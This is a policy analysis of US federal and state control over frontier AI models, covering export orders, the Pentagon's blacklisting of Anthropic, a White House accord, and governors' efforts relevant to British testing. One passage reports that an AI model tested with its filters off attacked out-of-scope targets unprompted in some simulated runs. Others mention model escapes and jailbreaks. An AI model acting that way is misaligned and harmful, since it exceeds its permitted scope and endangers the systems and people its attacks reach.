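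Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. The company had an obvious interest in these results, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, supported part of its case. She had read the research at Anthropic's request and explained that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. She and other security leaders publicly called for an end to the controls, iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

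The department lifted the order after 18 days. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government several things:

- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the government's testers;
- quick warning of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- dedicated research teams and a large allocation of computing power.

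Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). These promises resemble what AISI asks of companies, but the US government had just shown that it could take a model off the market.

The order's legal basis was open to dispute. When a British researcher queries Mythos, the model's weights stay on a server that may well be in the United States. Under the Commerce Department's older guidance on cloud computing, using software remotely generally counted as a service rather than an export, and a company could argue that the same applies to AI models. But a legal challenge would be difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. A developer with no product to sell also has a strong reason to settle.

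The Commerce Department could use the same power to stop AISI's tests by requiring a licence to share Mythos 5.1 with any foreign government and then refusing one for AISI. Anthropic would have to obey. A ban on all foreign nationals is harder to sustain, because American developers employ many of them and sell to customers around the world. A future order aimed at foreign testers would disrupt the companies' business much less, so they might resist it less.

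### Contracts and the Pentagon's blacklist

The federal government can also threaten a company's government contracts. Anthropic had provided AI models to the Defense Department for classified systems. In early 2026 it refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ended the contract, according to The Indian Express. Federal agencies can switch suppliers without a new statute, though they must follow procurement law and the contract's terms.

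The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step that did require a statute. Congress has let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. A disagreement about how the military may use a product looks very different from that danger. Anthropic sued in two courts in March 2026.

The first court rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court, ruling that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a second statute, while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional and did not settle whether the designation was legal. By early May the White House was drafting guidance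 to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

This dispute had nothing to do with a foreign government, but other developers could see what might happen if they refused. A designation can do more damage than a lost contract because other military suppliers may stop using the company's products too. If the White House asked a developer to keep a model from AISI, the developer's executives would probably remember Anthropic's experience, including that the courts gave it only partial protection in the first months.

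California has taken a modest step to offset federal pressure on companies. Governor Newsom ordered state officials to make their own assessment when the federal government designates a company a supply chain risk. If they find no such risk, California may keep the company as a contractor. The order also requires companies that want state contracts to explain their policies on matters such as bias, surveillance and child sexual abuse material.

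Under California's order, a company does not automatically lose its state business when it receives a federal designation. The order does not restore federal contracts or reassure other Pentagon suppliers, and California cannot issue an export licence. A foreign government could copy the idea by promising to judge American suppliers for itself. Continued sales to British hospitals and Canadian ministries would give some reassurance to a company worried about losing the Pentagon's business.

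### What the White House accord asks of companies

On 29 September, five days after Politico's story, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Butcher describes it as self-regulation.

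None of these reported terms forbids or requires a company to work with AISI. An outside auditor could help foreign governments if companies published its findings, but not if it reported only to a company's board. The accord also gives the White House another way to make requests of each developer.

Trump's new AI task force went further on 9 October and said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Federal officials could learn from those reports about escapes that SB 53 doesn't require developers to report, but Washington would still decide whether to warn other countries.

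### The case for federal control

A powerful model can find flaws in software before anyone has fixed them. Suppose a new model discovers a flaw in a program that controls power stations in Ohio and Yorkshire. If foreign testers have the model before American engineers have fixed the flaw, a leak from the testers' lab could help an attacker exploit it. The US official quoted by Politico gave essentially this reason.

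Outside access can also make a model easier to steal. According to Butcher, former AISI chief scientist Geoffrey Irving told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. An extra group of testers gives spies another target. The added risk is fairly small if the testers use the model through a secure connection and never hold its weights.

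There is also a good argument against leaving the choice to companies. A developer that hopes to build a data centre in a country may be too quick to trust that country's officials, and the federal government has intelligence about foreign agencies that no company has. Two days before the June order, Anthropic itself had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic objected that the order did not follow principles of fair and fact-based regulation.

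These reasons support a short head start for American testers, but they do little to justify keeping a close ally out for long. A power station in Yorkshire runs the same software as one in Ohio, and British engineers can't repair a flaw they haven't heard of. A second laboratory may also notice what the first one missed, and American officials have as much reason as British ones to want its findings. AISI, for example, tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off and found that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to.

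Washington and London could settle most of this with a written rule, such as one giving AISI each new model within ten days of the US government receiving it. The US government already has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported, so it would know when the ten days began. Britain could also ask the Commerce Department to exempt AISI in advance from any export order on a model.

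### If a company has already promised Britain access

The difference between a request and an order also matters under SB 53. If a developer's framework promised four weeks of testing by AISI, SB 53 would hold the developer to that promise. If the Commerce Department forbade the developer to share the model, federal law would prevail, and California could not penalise the developer for obeying it. But a request made in a phone call from the White House has no legal force, so California's Attorney General could still sue if the developer skipped the test because of one.

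That would give a developer a defensible reason to refuse an informal request, or at least to ask for a written order that a court might review. The developer's lawyers would probably try to add an exception to the promise. Britain could accept "unless US law forbids it", but it should resist "subject to US government guidance", which would let US officials cancel the test with an unpublished request.

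## Have states built an AI counterpart to the Climate Alliance?

States have not yet built an AI counterpart to the US Climate Alliance. In autumn 2026 governors from both parties agreed on principles for AI, but they mainly want Congress to act, and want the federal government to lead on international cooperation. The three states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, have similar statutes but no common organisation.

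### The governors' council

Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, announced a bipartisan group of governors in early October, days after Trump and six technology executives signed their voluntary accord. Moore called the White House meeting a "billionaire boys club" and said that, without federal leadership, governors "cannot just sit on our hands", according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. He chairs the National Governors Association (NGA), through which governors of both parties deal with the federal government, and its vice-chair, the Indiana Republican Mike Braun, joined him.

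In 2025, 17 Republican governors wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. They argued that states had curbed AI's "worst excesses" while encouraging its growth, according to CIO Dive. In September 2026 Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, published an open letter asking Congress for a national framework for frontier AI. He wanted mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations and protection for employees who raise concerns, according to Rascon in *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. Cox also asked leaders in other states to promote "pro-human AI", but he did not want a moratorium on AI development.

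By 22 November Moore's effort was called the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Cox and North Carolina's Democratic governor, Josh Stein, now led it with Moore and Braun. The NGA published the council's principles that day. They are meant to help states build a shared approach, make state rules more consistent and inform the incoming Congress, according to the NGA's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

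| | US Climate Alliance | Governors' AI council |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Federal withdrawal from a treaty | Federal inaction on AI |
| Joint promise | Emissions targets for members' own states | No measurable target |
| Organisation | Its own full-time staff | Part of the NGA |
| Foreign partners | A dialogue with Canada and Mexico within six months | None publicly known |

The council published its principles less than two months after Moore announced the group, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the Climate Alliance had a target on its first day.

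### What the principles leave to Washington

*'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the principles, the federal government would deal with the national and international risks of AI development. States would protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI in areas the states are already responsible for. The governors also want rules that respond to credible evidence, avoid duplication and don't favour large companies. Independent reviewers would examine advanced models, and developers would have to report serious security breaches and safety incidents.

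Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that the governors urge the federal government to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation. They also warn it against overreach and will use the NGA's standing Principles of Federalism to judge any attempt to override state law.

The federal government can lead on international cooperation without being the only level of government involved. The principles are not law, so a governor can still sign an MOU with Britain within constitutional limits. But if a Canadian official asked the council for help with incident reports, the council would probably say that this was a matter for the State Department.

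The division between development and use may matter more. Most of SB 53's requirements cover how companies develop and test models, which the principles assign largely to the federal government. The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes a similar division. Governors could therefore accept a federal law that overrode SB 53's main duties, as long as they kept their powers over consumer protection, work and children's safety. They haven't said they would, and the warning about federalism gives them a reason to object.

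Others have proposed similar bargains. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also accepts a special federal role in cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. However, it insists in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that states keep full authority until Congress "enacts and implements a truly strong federal framework".

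Foreign governments have good reason to want the governors to adopt that condition, because it would keep California's incident rule in force until the federal rule took effect.

The council's stated purpose may also discourage foreign partners. Townhall quotes the governors' warning that the United States "will not win the AI technological race" unless the public trusts AI's safety. A German or Kenyan minister might hesitate to join an effort whose name implies American dominance. Still, the governors and the 22 signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal both want independent testing and the reporting of serious incidents. They could press Congress for the same provisions without signing a joint agreement.

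### Similar laws, separate officials

California, New York and Illinois have not announced a formal coalition, a common incident form or a joint technical team. Even sharing confidential reports with each other could be difficult, because SB 53 lets Californian officials send an incident report to "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. If a developer had to report an escaped model to California but not to New York, New York's officials might learn no more about it than Canada's. California's legislature could fix this for both with one amendment that adds other states' regulators and the governments of affected countries to the list of recipients.

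State attorneys general have worked together more directly. The 15 states that questioned OpenAI in August did not each need a frontier AI law, because attorneys general can use older laws against deceptive business practices. In 1998, a coalition of 46 states reached a settlement with the largest tobacco companies that restricted their marketing across the country. A similar settlement with an AI developer could change how it tests models everywhere, and foreign governments could read the terms.

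This cooperation depends on who holds office. Iowa's attorney general led the August coalition, but Democrats won the attorney general's office there in November, as they did in Georgia, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. The new attorneys general may pursue OpenAI as firmly as their predecessors did, or they may have other priorities. A foreign ministry with evidence about an incident would do well to contact them early.

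Governors have also acted separately. CBS News reports that governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued executive orders or took other steps on AI in the month before Moore's announcement. Some of these measures matter more abroad than others. California's order led to the November proposals for independent testing and emergency shutdowns, while Moore's set rules for data centres. *AI, Innovation, and Workforce Initiatives* describes a broader Maryland AI framework that covers responsible development, workers and children.

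Cox in Utah and Greg Abbott in Texas, both Republicans, have cracked down on data centre development too. States have real power here because they can influence where companies build. But a limit on construction in Utah does little for a Canadian government worried about a model escaping from a test, and the company can usually build elsewhere.

### How AI differs from climate

AI regulation has to reach far fewer companies than climate policy does. Cutting emissions requires changes in power stations, vehicles, farms and buildings everywhere, and even with 24 governors, the Climate Alliance covers less than half of US emissions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so one legislature can reach much of the AI industry. A developer that left the state would still have to comply with California's SB 53.

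This concentration in one state helps the states, but it also makes foreign governments dependent on that state's politics. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, no other state had a comparable law ready to replace it.

Companies outside a state's reach also matter more in AI than in climate policy. If California avoids emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, the climate benefits whatever Texas does. But careful testing by four AI developers does not prevent an outbreak if a fifth releases a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. A coalition that covers most developers may therefore achieve less than its share of the industry suggests, especially if the least careful developer is in China.

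**Measuring results.** People who disagree about how much the Alliance's policies reduced emissions can still use the same unit. There is no equivalent measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The number of reported incidents is a poor substitute because it can rise when models become more dangerous or when developers report incidents more honestly.

States could instead measure how well they do the work. They could publish how many frontier models independent testers examined before release, how long developers took to report incidents, and how many faults developers had repaired a month later. A foreign government could use those figures to decide whether a state was worth working with, although they would not show that the world was safer.

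In 2017, the governors who formed the Climate Alliance could adopt the US target under the Paris Agreement, which almost every country had joined. Governors who want to act on AI have no such target. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the Biden administration signed, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not specify what tests a frontier model must pass.

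CSIS points out that international meetings have also shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal brought the discussion back to safety but set no thresholds. A governor could endorse the appeal today, much as governors endorsed the Paris goals. To match the Climate Alliance, the governor would also need a specific promise to put into state law, such as independent testing before every frontier release. Foreign governments could make this easier by agreeing on a short model text that parliaments and state legislatures could both adopt.

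National security is probably the states' most serious disadvantage in AI governance. Climate change also affects security, but state officials can set an electricity standard without handling military secrets, whereas a report about a frontier model may describe a flaw in the software that controls power stations. The three areas that Americans for Responsible Innovation considers closely tied to national security also cover much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53, the state law that most interests foreign governments, therefore deals with subjects on which the federal government has its strongest claim to take over.

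States lead in several fields where people use AI. *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* (Trooper Sanders, 2026) lists health, education, insurance, professional licensing, land use and crime. A state acting alone can, for example, decide what checks a hospital must make before it lets an AI model recommend treatment. Such rules protect people in that state and give other countries something to copy, but they come after the model has been built.

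California starts from a better legal position on frontier AI development than it had on car emissions, because SB 53 needed no federal waiver that a hostile administration could revoke. The state still lacks the federal government's powers over exports and intelligence.

### A new set of governors

Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027, has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown authority, which suggests continuity. He was California's attorney general when the state successfully defended its carbon market link with Quebec, so he already knows what federal lawyers are likely to say about an agreement with a foreign government. But he has not yet shown whether he would sign one on AI.

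Many other governors will be new. Nineteen governors-elect attended the NGA's November training forum in Utah, according to the National Governors Association's *ICYMI* (2026). Lau and colleagues note that Democrats will hold a majority of governorships for the first time since 2011. This may help frontier laws, since the three states that have passed them have Democratic governors. But it could also make AI safety a partisan issue and Republican governors less willing to join.

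So far AI has divided the parties less than climate did. Three of the council's four leaders, Braun, Cox and Stein, have terms that run until January 2029. NGA chairs serve for one year and the vice-chair normally takes over, so Braun, a Republican, should lead the association from the summer of 2027. Keith reports that Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose frontier AI bill failed, told a Washington audience that state lawmakers were working across party lines on AI.

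A governor's support may not be enough, however. In February 2026 Cox backed Trump's aim of American AI dominance, but not at the expense of state safety laws, according to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026). Fiefia's bill still failed after the White House opposed it and legislators from Cox's own party gave way.

### Are the governors running for president?

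CBS News notes that AI could matter early in the next presidential campaign. Governors often run for president, and Newsom is a likely candidate in 2028, though Moore has said he is not running. Critics can reasonably ask whether such politicians want to solve a problem or to be seen opposing Trump. An ambitious governor may prefer a quick announcement with a foreign leader to two years of work on reporting rules.

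Political ambition can also produce useful laws. Newsom rejected mandatory outside audits in 2024, but in 2026, when voters were far more worried about AI, he proposed independent testing and a power to halt dangerous models. Foreign governments can use the result even if he changed his mind to win votes. They should worry more about what happens when voters lose interest.

Statutes offer some protection against a change of governor. SB 53 stays in force after Newsom leaves unless legislators repeal it or a federal law displaces it, while a new governor can cancel an executive order alone. Orders also go out of date quickly. Moore told CBS News that parts of his 2024 AI order were "antiquated now".

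A statute can be fragile too. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 fell before the governor who signed it left office. The state had postponed the act's original duties, so companies had not yet had to comply with them. SB 53 is safer from repeal because it has applied since January 2026 and developers have already written the documents it requires. Repealing it would save them less than stopping a law before it took effect.

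### Who would do the technical work?

According to Townhall, the four leaders of the governors' council acknowledged that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. The admission is uncomfortable for people who want a say in the rules, but it is also a good reason to hire specialists.

The National Governors Association's (NGA) existing joint work on AI concentrates on employment. A working group of governors' advisers from more than 20 states began in January 2026 and was to meet every two months and deliver a guide to AI and jobs in November, according to the NGA's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work*. The NGA also has a $1 million partnership with the organisation RAISE US to develop policies such as incentives for companies to retrain workers, according to its *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*. Both projects could help people whose jobs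 change, but neither enables states to test frontier models.

States could become useful partners without matching the $300 million that the June draft in Congress offered the federal testing centre. Ten specialists paid $300,000 each would cost California $3 million a year, a tiny share of its budget of more than $300 billion. Hiring them would be harder, because frontier developers can pay them far more and state pay rules may not allow even $300,000.

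California, New York and Illinois could share one team to avoid competing for the same few people. The team could design a common incident form, check developers' published frameworks and advise attorneys general during investigations. Each state would still make its own decisions, so the arrangement should raise fewer constitutional problems than a joint regulator.

Britain could help by lending the team AISI researchers and training state staff in London. It plans to consider similar staff exchanges with Australia. Sharing staff is less risky than exchanging confidential reports, because researchers can teach testing methods without disclosing what a company told either government. Foreign diplomats could propose the arrangement to the new governors at the NGA's winter meeting in Washington, from 18 to 20 February 2027.
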